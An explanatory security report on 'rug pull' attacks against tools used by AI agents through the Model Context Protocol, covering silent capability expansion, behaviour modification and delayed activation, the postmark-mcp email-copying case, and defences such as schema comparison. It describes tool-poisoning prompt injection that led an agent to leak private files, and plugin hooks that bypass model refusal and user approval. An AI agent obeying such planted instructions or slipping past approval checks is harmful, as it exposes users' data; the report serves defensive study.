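# How approved software tools turn malicious: silent capability expansion, behaviour modification and delayed activation

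## How a tool is approved and what can change afterwards

In software security, a rug pull is a malicious change to a tool that a user or organisation has already approved. Approval usually happens once, when somebody installs or first uses the tool. Its developers keep changing it afterwards by publishing new versions, replacing libraries or rewriting the code that runs on their servers. They need this freedom to fix faults and add features, but it also makes rug pulls possible. Browser extensions and software packages have been vulnerable to these attacks for many years. Since 2025, security researchers have also studied rug pulls in the tools that AI agents use.

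An AI agent is an application in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes actions as well as producing text. It reads files, queries a database or sends an email by calling tools, which are ordinary programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), describes it as the de facto standard. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's main programming kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project that maintains the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

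### From connection to call

The MCP server offers the tools, and the MCP client is the part of the AI application that exchanges messages with the server. The server may run on the user's own computer, where the AI application starts it, or on somebody else's, where the application reaches it over the internet. To connect the two, the user typically adds a short name for the server to a configuration file, along with the command that starts it or its web address.

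The client then requests the server's list of tools. (Older versions of the protocol began with a formal handshake, which Model Context Protocol (2026) removed in July 2026.) The server replies with a definition of each tool. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts and the values they may take. The specification's example is a weather tool whose schema requires one piece of text, the location. The application passes these definitions to the language model, which uses them to choose a tool for the user's request.

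Before the tool runs, the application may ask the user for permission. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. The protocol prescribes no particular form of approval, so applications differ. The client from GitLab, a platform for software developers, makes the user approve every tool in each session by default. A setting in its configuration file lets the user approve chosen tools in advance, or all current and future tools from a server. In the code editor VS Code, approval depends on the session's permissions, the organisation's policy and what the user has approved before, according to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*.

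The effect of an approval depends on what the application stores. The *permissions.json reference* for Cursor, another code editor, describes rules that combine a server name and a tool name. The server name is the label the user wrote in the configuration file, and a wildcard can replace either part. The editor Zed identifies MCP tools in the same way. Neither format has a place for a version number or a hash, a short fingerprint of a text that changes if the text is altered, so a rule keeps matching as long as the names stay the same.

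Once the user has approved a tool, the model chooses when to use it and fills in the arguments. The client then sends the server a call containing the tool's name, the arguments and some details about itself. The call does not refer to the definition that the user approved. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the application adds to the model's context.

### Three layers and the ways they change

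The definition is only the outermost layer of a tool, and it consists entirely of text that the server supplies. It may include annotations, such as one that marks the tool as read-only, but a tool marked this way can still delete files. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that all annotations are hints, and that clients must distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

Each tool definition has an implementation, the code that runs when the client sends a call. If the server is local, that code is on the user's disk, where a specialist could inspect it, but if the server is remote, the code stays on the operator's machines and the client receives only the responses.

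The last layer is the resources that the code can reach: files, passwords, network connections and online accounts. (MCP also uses the word "resources" in a different sense, for data items that a server offers to an application.) A local server often runs with the privileges of the user who started it, and Shen and colleagues point out that it can then access any credential that user can. A remote server can reach whatever the model sends it as arguments, plus any accounts the user has given it access to. The tool's definition does not state these limits, and MCP's standard format has no list of permissions.

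A local server most often changes through a new release. Developers distribute local servers as packages through public registries, and if the configuration always takes the latest version, the application will run the new code the next time it starts the server. The release may change both the tool's definition and its implementation, or only the implementation. Most packages also depend on libraries that other people maintain, so a library update can change the implementation even when the server's developers change nothing.

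When a tool runs on a remote server, its operator can replace the code without the user installing anything. The next call runs the new version, and no file on the user's computer changes.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification also allows a server to change its tools in the middle of a session. A server that has declared support for change notices should send one when this happens. Since July 2026, these notices go only to clients that have subscribed to them, and other clients find out when they next fetch the tool list. Each list now carries a lifetime, five minutes in the example from Model Context Protocol (2026), but the specification treats this as an estimate and lets servers change their tools sooner. In practice, notices have sometimes not been sent at all. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) reports that MCP's Python software development kit updated tools without sending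 any. Even a working notice offers little protection against a malicious change, because the server that made the change is also responsible for reporting it.

The specification lets the tool list vary with the credentials in the request, so that each caller gets only the tools it may use. If an organisation reviews tools centrally, the reviewer's account may therefore get a different list from the one a colleague's agent receives.

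A tool's reach can grow even less noticeably. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a server starts with permission to read a user's code on GitHub, later requests write permission for a new feature, and keeps that permission after the developers withdraw the feature. A local server's reach can even grow without any change to the tool, for instance when the user saves a file of passwords in a folder the server can read.

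Configuration files also matter because they determine which server a name refers to. In VS Code, server configurations stored in a project folder inherit the user's trust in that folder, and the documentation advises users to review other people's changes to them first. If approval is tied only to the name, anyone who can edit the configuration can switch to a different server and keep the approved name.

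### Who makes the change

The provider may have planned the attack from the start and offered a useful tool to win approval, or someone else may have turned an honest provider's tool malicious later. Shen and colleagues imagine a calculator tool that passes its first review. Six months later, somebody takes over the maintainer's account and rewrites the description so that the agent gives away cloud credentials. In another of their scenarios, a server's domain registration expires, an attacker buys the domain, and every client that had the old address connects to the attacker's machines. A buyer can also take over a software project along with its users. The author of a library deep in the chain of dependencies has similar power over the tool, and the user has probably never heard of them.

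These examples are invented, but they illustrate a limit on what a careful buyer can do. Checking a provider's reputation before approval may expose a fraud, but it cannot expose a theft or sale that has not happened yet.

### A check at one time, a use at another

Computer scientists call the underlying flaw "time of check to time of use". For example, a program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file. An attacker who swaps the file between the two steps makes the program write where it should not. With an approved tool, the interval between check and use can last for months, so the attacker does not need precise timing. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which describes a system for collecting intelligence on MCP threats, states that a server that passed an audit may later behave entirely differently, because MCP neither pins tool descriptions to a version nor identifies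 them by their content.

The failure takes two forms. In the first, the client keeps using the definition it already has while the code behind it changes. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) stress this form in *ETDI*, a proposal for a security extension to MCP, where they note that clients typically do not fetch and verify a tool's full definition again before each call. In the second, the client fetches the new definition and passes it to the model without comparing it with the old one. The security researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani, quoted in an article by Mello, is describing this form when he says that the approval "references a definition that no longer exists". Fetching the tool list more often fixes neither problem unless the client also compares what it receives with what the user saw.

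*ChainWatch* (2026), which proposes a way to detect attacks that unfold over several calls, states that clients have no built-in mechanism for noticing such a change and that the specification does not require anyone to log calls. Although the protocol supplies no such mechanism, the client receives the full text of every definition, so its developers can store a copy and compare. They cannot do this for the code on a remote server. Prompting the user before every call does not solve this problem either, because the user approves a name and some arguments without seeing the code that will handle them.

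### What counts as a rug pull

Cryptocurrency traders already used "rug pull" for schemes whose promoters attract investors and then vanish with the money. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) extended the term to MCP tools. In that post, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer described a malicious server that changes a tool's description after the client has approved it. They compared this with packages on the Python Package Index, a public registry, that turn harmful after their first upload. Invariant Labs soon demonstrated the attack on an agent connected to WhatsApp.

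That first description concerned only the text of the definition. In June 2025 Bhatt and colleagues widened the term to include any case where the provider maliciously alters a tool's functionality, data access patterns or permission requirements after the user has consented, without triggering a new request for consent. This covers changes to the tool's implementation and to what it can access. Read literally, it excludes an attacker who has taken over the provider's server, yet their own example allows for that. The broader reading makes more sense, because the user's position is the same whoever made the change.

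Rug pulls are easy to confuse with two related attacks. One is tool poisoning, which Invariant Labs used in the same post to mean hiding instructions for the AI model in a tool's description. The company tested this with a tool presented as a way to add two numbers. The description contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents in a spare argument, and the agent in Cursor followed them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the argument's full contents. The instructions were there from the beginning, so someone who read the whole description before approving the tool could have found them. A rug pull may deliver the same kind of text, but only after the user has had that chance to review the description.

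In squatting, an attacker impersonates a trusted tool by copying its name and description, hoping that the user or the model will pick the wrong copy. Checking who published the tool guards against this, but it does not help when the genuine publisher's tool changes.

The literature uses attack labels inconsistently. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool squatting" in their title but call the same attack "tool poisoning" in the text. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) also applies "tool poisoning" to tools with misleading names.

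### The Daily Wallpaper tool

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate a rug pull with an invented tool, "Daily Wallpaper". Version 1.0 downloads a picture and sets it as the desktop background, and asks permission only to use the internet and change the wallpaper. The user approves. Weeks later, the provider, or an attacker who has compromised the server, changes the code so that the tool also searches the user's Documents folder for files containing financial keywords and uploads them. The tool is still labelled version 1.0. In the longer account in *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, a design document for the same proposal, the user notices nothing because the wallpaper keeps changing every day and no new prompt appears.

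The story simplifies two things. Standard MCP tool definitions have no version field or list of permissions, so many users approve a tool with less information than the story suggests. And although the paper describes a change to "server-side logic", a program that sets the desktop background and searches a local folder must have some part running on the user's computer. Daily Wallpaper is easiest to picture as a local MCP server that the user installed as a package.

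Small changes to the tool can illustrate each pattern this report covers. For example, an update might add an optional argument for a folder to take pictures from, which lets the tool read any directory on the computer. Because the client matches approvals by name, it does not prompt the user again. This is silent capability expansion, in which an approved tool gains new powers without a new request for approval.

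Suppose instead that the tool's name, description and schema stay the same, and that it uses only the access it always had, to the internet and the desktop background. One morning it displays a picture containing a fake message from the user's bank. This is behaviour modification, in which an existing action does something different behind the same interface.

In delayed activation, a provider might maintain a harmless wallpaper tool for a year and then, once a hundred thousand people have installed it, publish a release that copies their documents. Alternatively, the first release could already contain the harmful code, set to stay inactive until a certain date, so that the tool's behaviour changes without any change to its files.

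The original story fits all of these descriptions. After working well for weeks, the tool gains access to the Documents folder without asking, and a familiar action does something new under an unchanged interface. Silent capability expansion and behaviour modification describe what changes, while delayed activation describes when. The distinctions matter because they determine what a defender could have seen. Comparing the old and new tool definitions would reveal the folder argument in the schema, but not the false message from the bank. A month's trial before approval would have caught nothing in a tool that behaved well for a year.

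### How published catalogues divide the ground

Shen and colleagues classify these attacks differently. Their list of 38 threat categories has a single entry for rug pulls, MCP-16, "Rug Pull / Dynamic Behavior Change". Its examples include a description swapped after an audit, a server address redirected to an attacker, a back door added behind the same interface, a compromised dependency, and a series of small changes that are harmful only in combination. The entry is broad and overlaps with others. A malicious release from a stolen account fits both MCP-16 and MCP-26, "Supply Chain Compromise". MCP-27, "Missing Integrity Verification", covers the weakness that lets both kinds of attack succeed.

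The other widely used entry comes from SAFE-MCP, a framework modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. *SAFE-T1201* (2025) treats the delay as the defining feature: the attacker deploys a tool that looks legitimate and modifies it once users trust it. The full entry also covers changes in server code that leave the visible definition untouched. The framework now belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and is called SAF-MCP. The summary in OpenSSF's *SAF-MCP* mentions only changes to the tool definition.

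| Event | MCP-38, by Shen and colleagues | SAF-MCP, by OpenSSF |
|---|---|---|
| An approved tool gains new powers | MCP-16, or MCP-05 where permissions pile up over time | SAF-T1201 |
| An existing action changes behind the same interface | MCP-16 | SAF-T1201 |
| A tool turns malicious after a harmless period | MCP-16 | SAF-T1201 |
| An attacker distributes a server package with a back door | MCP-26 | SAF-T1002 |
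| A description contains hidden instructions from the start | MCP-10 | SAF-T1001 |
| A tool or server impersonates another | MCP-13 | SAF-T1004 |

SAF-MCP sorts attacks by the attacker's aim at each stage. It classes poisoning and impersonation as ways of getting in, and a rug pull as "persistence", a way of keeping access. That fits an attacker who planned the change from the start better than one who steals a publishing account, because the thief gets in through the malicious update.

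A listing in either catalogue doesn't show that an attack has harmed anyone. Shen and colleagues included only threats that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in the field, but their main sources for MCP-16 are the ETDI proposal, whose example is invented, and a collection of proof-of-concept attacks. SAFE-MCP dates the first observation of rug pulls to April 2025 and credits it to Invariant Labs, who were describing a weakness they had found. Counting cases across catalogues is even harder because the term "rug pull" is defined differently. Shen and colleagues count an update that brings in a malicious library as a rug pull, while *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* classes malicious libraries as code injection and reserves "rug pull" for a tool or agent that was adversarial from the start.

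## Silent capability expansion

In silent capability expansion, a change lets an approved tool do something that the approval did not cover, and nobody asks the user about it. If the client explains the new capability and the user accepts it, the expansion is not silent. An unannounced update that only corrects a spelling mistake doesn't count either, because it adds no capability. The folder argument added to Daily Wallpaper meets both conditions.

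An expanded tool often gives new power to the agent rather than the provider, because the agent fills in the tool's arguments. Outsiders can influence the agent through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them when it reads the text. A provider may therefore add an option for good reasons, and an attacker can then steer the agent into using it. For this reason, *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) treats an honest provider's careless update as a threat, as well as a malicious provider's update.

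### How a tool gains new powers

The most visible form of capability expansion is a new tool on a server the user has already approved. The expansion is silent if the existing approval covers the new tool. A Cursor rule that names a single tool will not cover a new one, but a wildcard rule will, and so will GitLab's setting for approving a whole server. With an approval that broad, a calendar server that could only read appointments might add a tool for sending invitations, and the agent could use it immediately.

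Developers routinely add features to their MCP servers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,273 versions of 515 servers and found that new tools and new optional arguments were among the six most common kinds of change. A client that treated every addition as an attack would mostly raise false alarms.

A new argument on an existing tool is harder to notice because the tool keeps its name and general purpose. An update can also widen the range of values that an existing argument accepts. In a demonstration by Ameur and colleagues, a deployment tool at first accepts only the test environment. An update then extends the list of permitted environments, so the agent can deploy software to environments that were previously off limits.

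A tool's capabilities can also expand through fields that its schema doesn't declare. MCP tools receive their arguments as an object, which is a set of named fields. According to JSON Schema's reference page *object*, an object accepts undeclared fields unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. For tools that take no arguments, Model Context Protocol recommends a schema that rejects undeclared fields but also permits one that accepts them.

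When an update opens a closed object, the client can no longer list everything that the agent may send. The server might ignore the extra fields or act on them. Opening an object can also hide a later expansion. For example, one release might open the object and the next might declare a field for a web address where the tool sends its results. A client that compares only these two releases will find nothing new in the second, because the first already accepted any field name.

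The last form uses plugins, which are packages of extra features that some agent applications accept. A plugin can contain commands that the application runs automatically when a certain event occurs, without a tool call. An update can add such a command to a plugin that the user installed for another purpose.

### The shell argument in Desktop Commander

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run terminal commands and work with files on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the schema for its `execute_command` tool allowed only two arguments, the command and a time limit. In version 0.1.35, released in spring 2025, the developers added an optional `shell` argument that accepts any string. A shell is the program that interprets typed commands. Common examples are bash and zsh on Mac and Linux, and PowerShell and Command Prompt on Windows.

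This was an ordinary feature. The developers announced it in Desktop Commander's release notes, *wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, and explained that it would make switching between PowerShell and Command Prompt easier for Windows users. Every call that worked in the old version still works in the new one.

This is a problem if an organisation approved the tool on the condition that its commands pass a check, such as a list of forbidden commands. The list's author probably wrote it for one shell. Shells use different names for similar commands and interpret punctuation differently, so the same text can have different effects. Once the agent can choose the shell, the list no longer determines what may run, even though the organisation still enforces it unchanged. The author would need to add a rule about the `shell` argument, but has no reason to unless they hear about the update.

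The same release changed how the server's own restrictions work. The developers replaced Desktop Commander's separate tools for allowing and blocking particular commands and paths with a general settings tool, `set_config_value`, which can change the blocked commands, the permitted folders and the default shell. An agent can call this tool, and the developers advised users to change settings in a separate chat from their main work. They also began blocking potentially dangerous commands by default, so the release tightened some controls while it loosened others. In March 2026 they restricted the tool to known settings to prevent prompt injection from tampering with the server's internal state, according to the release notes, *wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.2.38*.

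Users can easily miss such changes. Desktop Commander's current instructions include a one-line installer, after which the server updates itself whenever the user restarts Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant.

### Compatibility and authority

Software developers usually judge an interface change by whether it is backward compatible, meaning that everything that worked before still works. The Desktop Commander update passes this test. Ameur and colleagues argue that clients should also check whether the change gives the agent more authority. SchemaCaps, the method they proposed in November 2026, checks this using the old and new input schemas.

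The method focuses on authority-bearing arguments, whose values can change what the tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs code. `shell` is one example. Others from real MCP servers include `webhookUrl`, an address that receives data from the web-scraping service Firecrawl, and `target_project_id`, which selects a project on GitLab. Search filters, page numbers and message text are not authority-bearing.

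An argument's name does not reliably indicate its role, so SchemaCaps uses a list of arguments that the client keeps and the server cannot edit. The client treats any argument missing from the list as authority-bearing. If there is no list, the client treats every argument as authority-bearing, which the paper calls the label-free mode.

A simplified schema for Daily Wallpaper shows how the two tests differ. The first version of the tool accepts a theme and nothing else:

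```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "theme": { "enum": ["nature", "city"] }
  },
  "required": ["theme"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The update adds an optional folder:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "theme": { "enum": ["nature", "city"] },
    "folder": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["theme"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The old schema accepts exactly two calls, one for each theme. The new schema accepts those two, as well as calls that combine either theme with any folder. If [S] stands for the set of calls that the old schema accepts and [S′] for the set that the new schema accepts, the update is backward compatible because every old call is also a new one:

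[S] ⊆ [S′]

To test for new authority, SchemaCaps looks only at the authority-bearing arguments, which form the set K. It collects every combination of values that these arguments can take across all accepted calls, written π_K[S]. The client may keep the old approval only if the new schema adds no combination to this set:

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

Here, `folder` is authority-bearing because it determines which files the tool reads. It was always absent under the old schema but can now be any string, so the update fails the test for authority.

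The two conditions run in opposite directions. Compatibility requires that the tool keep accepting all the old calls, while the authority test requires that it accept nothing new where authority is concerned. A change can pass both tests, fail both or pass only one:

| Change to the first version | Do all old calls still work? | Does the agent gain authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an optional `folder` | Yes | Yes |
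| Add `folder` and require it in every call | No | Yes |
| Remove the "city" theme | No | No |
| Add a "sea" theme | Yes | No |

The last row assumes that the client's list marks `theme` as harmless. In the label-free mode, the client would have to ask the user about the new theme too. It would not ask about removing the "city" theme, even though doing so breaks old calls. SchemaCaps is meant to protect the limits of an approval, and an agent whose call fails has not exceeded them.

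### Omitted arguments and other complications

An agent can affect what a tool does by leaving an argument out, so SchemaCaps compares effective values. The effective value is the one the agent supplies or, if it supplies none, the default that the schema declares. If there is neither, SchemaCaps records ⊥, which means that the server sets the value.

In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested two versions of GitHub's MCP server using a call that creates a code repository and gives only its name. Version 1.3 creates a public repository by default, while version 1.4 creates a private one. They found a similar difference in Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud service, where one test version enables public network access if the call doesn't mention it and the next disables it. Both updates made the tool safer, but an operator who returns to the older version reverses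 the improvement. An agent that prepared its call for GitHub's version 1.4 could then make a private project public. Both GitHub versions can create either kind of repository, but SchemaCaps still requires the client to ask again whenever a declared default changes, because the same call can now have a different result.

An update can also expand a tool's capabilities by removing an argument. Suppose that every call to a reporting tool must name a recipient, and an update deletes that field. The server now chooses who receives the report instead of the agent, and a rule about recipients has nothing left to check. Ameur and colleagues overlooked this case at first. They tested their method on 600 artificial schema changes, 330 of which added authority, and the version they submitted for review missed 27 of those. In 24 of the 27, the update had removed a field that was required or had a default.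 After they corrected the method, it caught all 330, as well as all 333 in a second set. A rule based on compatibility alone missed 272 of the first 330.

Checking each argument separately can also miss an expansion. For example, a tool might identify a project by either a number or a path, with a schema that requires at least one of them. If an update drops this requirement, each argument can still be present or absent, just as before, but a call can now omit both and leave the server to choose the project. SchemaCaps does not resolve such cases. If the old schema contains rules that link arguments, the client treats the answer as unknown and asks the user. This may happen more often in future, because a proposal to Model Context Protocol allows input schemas to combine conditions in this way, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes richer schemas as part of the protocol's July 2026 release.

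Shen and colleagues' examples of rug pulls include a series of small changes that are each harmless on their own. SchemaCaps addresses this, at least for powers that appear in the schema. Ameur and colleagues proved that if every update in a chain passes the authority test, the last version gives the agent no more authority than the first. They checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proof assumes that each comparison is right, but the software that makes the comparisons has been tested, not proved correct. The method also can't detect a change in the server's code if the schema stays the same.

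### Widened schemas in real servers

To find out whether real updates add authority, Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages from January 2025 to September 2026. The packages were the official reference servers and some of the most downloaded servers from other developers, all of which run on the user's computer. The researchers installed each release, requested its list of tools and compared that list with the one from the next release in the sample.

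They found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed between releases. In 580 of these, every old call remained valid, so a client that checks only for compatibility would have kept the approval without prompting the user. Yet 412 of the 580 widened the schema. The most common forms of widening were a new field on a closed object (167 cases), a wider range of values (134) and a newly opened object (129), and some changes included more than one.

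Most of the 412 were probably minor, since the label-free mode counts every new option, including an extra search filter. To find the serious ones, the researchers first used a program that flags arguments by name, and it picked out 84 changes. Two researchers then classified arguments by hand without seeing the program's results, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 and found another 10 that the program had missed, so at least 76 of the 580 compatible changes, or about 13%, added or widened an authority-bearing argument. The classification required judgement, and the two researchers initially disagreed on 29 of 176 arguments, mostly borderline cases that one of them had marked "unsure".

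All 84 serious changes that the program flagged were in six unofficial servers, and two of those servers accounted for 62 of the changes. The developers of one, which automates mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. In the other, an error-tracking server, 15 tools gained an argument for a regional web address. The results show that popular servers do gain authority through compatible updates, but they can't support an estimate for MCP servers in general, and Ameur and colleagues don't offer one. They report no malicious updates in the sample, and the changes they describe look like normal product development.

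These expansions are likely to be silent. None of the eight clients, programming kits and scanners the researchers surveyed is known to request approval again because a schema has widened.

### Commands that run without the model

Comparing tool schemas does not reveal the automatic commands that come with plugins. A harness is the program that gives a language model information and carries out its actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, both programming agents, are examples. Many harnesses support lifecycle hooks, configuration entries that run a command when an event occurs, such as the start of a session or a change to a file. Developers use hooks for routine jobs like checking code formatting after each edit.

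When the event occurs, the harness runs the command directly, with whatever access to the computer it has been given. The model does not choose the command and may never see it. This removes two safeguards that apply to tool calls: the model's chance to refuse and the user's chance to confirm.

*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) examines whether an update could exploit the trust already placed in a plugin. In its scenario, a user installs a harmless plugin, and the publisher later releases an update that adds a malicious hook. The researchers found that Claude Code's harness loaded newly added hooks without notifying the user or asking them to approve each one. The plugin kept the same name and publisher, and the harness extended the trust in the plugin to its new commands.

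In September 2026, the researchers tested 40 attack cases on seven harnesses with various language models, in 1,000 runs. They used isolated environments with artificial data and checked the effects from outside the harness. Every intended effect occurred in 77.0% of runs. Another 3.4% succeeded partly and the rest failed, but no harness explicitly blocked an attack. Success rates ranged from 52.5% to 92.5% across harnesses. Attacks that needed continuing network contact or lasting changes to the computer succeeded least often, which the researchers attribute partly to network and file restrictions.

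For those figures, Li and colleagues assumed that the user had installed the plugin and accepted the malicious update. They did not measure how often either would happen, so the 77.0% is not the chance that a publisher could compromise a typical user. It does show that once the update was in place, these harnesses did little to stop a new hook from taking effect. They recommend that harnesses ask for approval of each changed hook separately and give hooks only the access they need. If new hooks could not inherit the plugin's existing approval, accepting the update would not be enough for this attack to succeed.

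### How browsers ask again

Browser makers dealt with a similar problem years earlier. An extension for Google's Chrome browser must declare its permissions, such as access to the user's tabs or to particular websites. Chrome enforces these permissions and warns users about many of them at installation. If an update adds a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, according to Chrome for Developers' *Permission warning guidelines*. When a developer complained about this in the forum thread *Chrome is disabling the extension after update* (Vipul, 2017), Devlin Cronin replied that the behaviour was normal and existed for security and privacy.

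Other browsers can handle the waiting period differently. In a Mozilla design discussion, a Firefox developer recalled an agreement not to disable the installed version while the user decides whether to accept the update. Either approach can prevent silent expansion, as long as the new version does not run with its new permissions before the user agrees.

MCP clients cannot simply copy this system. Chrome can compare two lists of permissions because every extension must supply one and cannot exceed it. MCP has no such list. The input schema is an imperfect substitute because it describes the choices open to the agent but doesn't restrict what the server's code does with the user's files or network connection.

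Asking users to approve new permissions can also drive them away. When the developer Samuel Maddock updated a Chrome extension to require permission to change website settings, such as those for cookies, the camera and the microphone, Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the change. *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* reports that the extension lost that many users within a few days, compared with about 700 on a normal day. Maddock thought the users' suspicion was justified, since a legitimate request for more power looked the same to them as a malicious one.

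Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, aims to show as few permission warnings as possible while keeping them accurate, according to its *Extension Permissions* documentation. Some permissions produce no warning, and others produce none if the user has already accepted a broader one. For example, an extension that can access every website does not trigger the separate warning about tabs.

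### Powers that a tool already had

Those exceptions complicate the definition. An extension might have permission to read and change every website, but use it for two years only to give pages a dark background. If an update then starts collecting what users type into forms, Chrome will not prompt them again, because the extension needs no new permission. In the thread *Extension new permissions* (Lobanov, 2025), Oliver Dunk confirmed that Chrome shows no prompt if the user has already consented to something wider in scope.

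Whether this is silent capability expansion depends on what the approval covered. The user wanted dark pages and would probably say that they never agreed to password collection, which would mean the tool has gone beyond its approval. But the user also accepted a warning about access to every website, and the extension could have collected the same text on the first day, so its behaviour has changed but its capabilities have not grown.

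The term "silent capability expansion" is more useful if it covers only changes that exceed a recorded limit, such as a list of permissions, an input schema or an organisation's rule about which commands may run. A client can check an update against such a limit, but not against the purpose a user had in mind, since nobody recorded it. If a tool starts misusing a capability it already had, that is behaviour modification. The harm may be just as great, but a defender has to look for the misuse in the tool's actions.

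Under this reading, the same code change can be classified differently depending on what the tool could already do. In the original Daily Wallpaper story, the tool had permission only to use the internet and change the desktop background. If the operating system enforced that limit, a version that searches the Documents folder has gained a capability. But if the tool ran with all its user's privileges, as local MCP servers often do, it could always read the Documents folder, and its capabilities have not expanded when it starts doing so.

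Desktop Commander is a borderline case for the same reason. An early description from Desktop Commander warns that terminal commands can reach files outside the permitted folders. According to the release notes for version 0.1.35, users can also start a Linux environment from within the Windows shells, so a command could already open one interpreter from another. The `shell` argument therefore added convenience but no real power for somebody who had approved `execute_command` without conditions, while it removed a limit for an organisation whose rules kept the agent to a single shell. SchemaCaps would flag the update in both situations, because it compares the arguments and does not assess how much an agent could already do with the old ones.

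Approvals can also outlast the need for them. Chrome distinguishes between the permissions an extension currently uses and those the user has ever granted. If a new version drops a permission, Chromium still records it as granted, so a later version should be able to take it back without a prompt. Shen and colleagues give a similar example of a server that keeps write access to GitHub after its developers withdraw the feature. In both cases, a later update needs less new approval. Users and organisations can limit this by refusing broad access at the first approval and revoking permissions that a tool no longer needs.

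## Changed behaviour behind the same interface

Behaviour modification changes a tool's implementation while its name, description and input schema stay the same, as with Daily Wallpaper's fake bank message. Most such changes are harmless repairs. The best-documented malicious case is postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email that in September 2025 began secretly copying users' messages to an outside address.

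Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, offer a precise way to describe what goes wrong. They treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C), where D is the definition that the language model sees and C is the code. The two are inconsistent if either of these conditions holds:

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act  or  Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

Φ stands for the tool's function and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as altered files or transmitted data. The function must exactly match the one claimed in the tool's definition, but the effects only have to stay within those the definition discloses. If the definition says the tool may write a log file, a tool that never writes one is still consistent with it.

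Inconsistency is a property of a tool at one moment, whereas behaviour modification is a change from C to some other code C′ while D stays fixed. A definition that was accurate before a malicious change usually becomes inaccurate afterwards, but some definitions are too vague to be wrong. Shi and colleagues found a real tool with the description "Process some data", which would fit almost any replacement code.

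### Wrong results, new destinations and hidden actions

A modified tool may return a wrong result. Shi and colleagues found a tool that was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates, which a user would notice at once. A currency converter that was wrong by one per cent might go unnoticed for longer, although anyone could still catch the error by checking a second source.

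A modified tool may also send data to a different destination. Suppose a backup tool starts saving files to an attacker's storage account instead of the user's. The user will find out when they try to restore a file, unless the attacker also forwards the data to the user's account.

The hardest change to notice is an extra action alongside the correct result, because people and programs normally judge a tool by its results. In one of Shi and colleagues' illustrations, a tool searches the user's files, returns the right matches and also uploads the search terms to a remote server. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes servers that return hostile output from those that leak information behind legitimate responses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their method in *ProbeID*, which tests tools by their responses, "cannot see exfiltration that leaves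 responses unchanged". To find the extra action, a defender has to examine the code, the network traffic or the account that the tool acts on.

### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. The code for its official MCP server is on GitHub. In September 2025 an outside developer copied that code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The copied files still credited the original author, whom Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies as a Postmark employee. Postmark later said it had no involvement with the package and had never published its server on npm, which is why the name was free.

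Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version of postmark-mcp to 15 September. The early versions only sent email. Koi, the security company whose software flagged the later change, counted fifteen clean versions, although the numbers from 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 would make sixteen. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line that put a fixed address in the blind-copy (BCC) field of outgoing messages. Postmark's servers then delivered a copy to that address, on a domain that Koi linked to the developer. The visible recipients could not see the extra address because email hides BCC recipients from them.

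Snyk compared version 1.0.15 with version 1.0.18, the last one it recorded, and found no other notable difference. The code it published shows that an agent could have learned little from the interface. The `sendEmail` tool accepts a recipient, a subject, a message and several optional details, but has no field for copies. It has no description, so the new behaviour could not contradict one. After sending a message, it reports success and gives the message's identifier, recipient and subject. Release 1.0.18 also still reported the server version to clients as 1.0.0.

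Koi's statement that the package copied every email is slightly overstated, because in the code that Snyk published, a separate tool for sending emails from templates does not contain the added address.

The malicious version needed no new access because users had already given the server a credential for their Postmark account that let it send any message to any address. The change was therefore behaviour modification rather than silent capability expansion.

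This also made the theft hard to see on the network. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* (2026), a security vendor's guide, recommends restricting each server to its expected destinations, since a server that turns malicious typically has to contact the attacker. That restriction would not have stopped this theft, because the server sent Postmark the instruction to send a copy in the same request as the original email. The evidence was in the customer's email logs, which Koi, Snyk and Postmark all told users to check.

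Koi contacted the developer, who did not answer but deleted the package from npm. Snyk found it gone on 25 September. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reported that the theft had lasted for months, but the package had existed for only about ten days.

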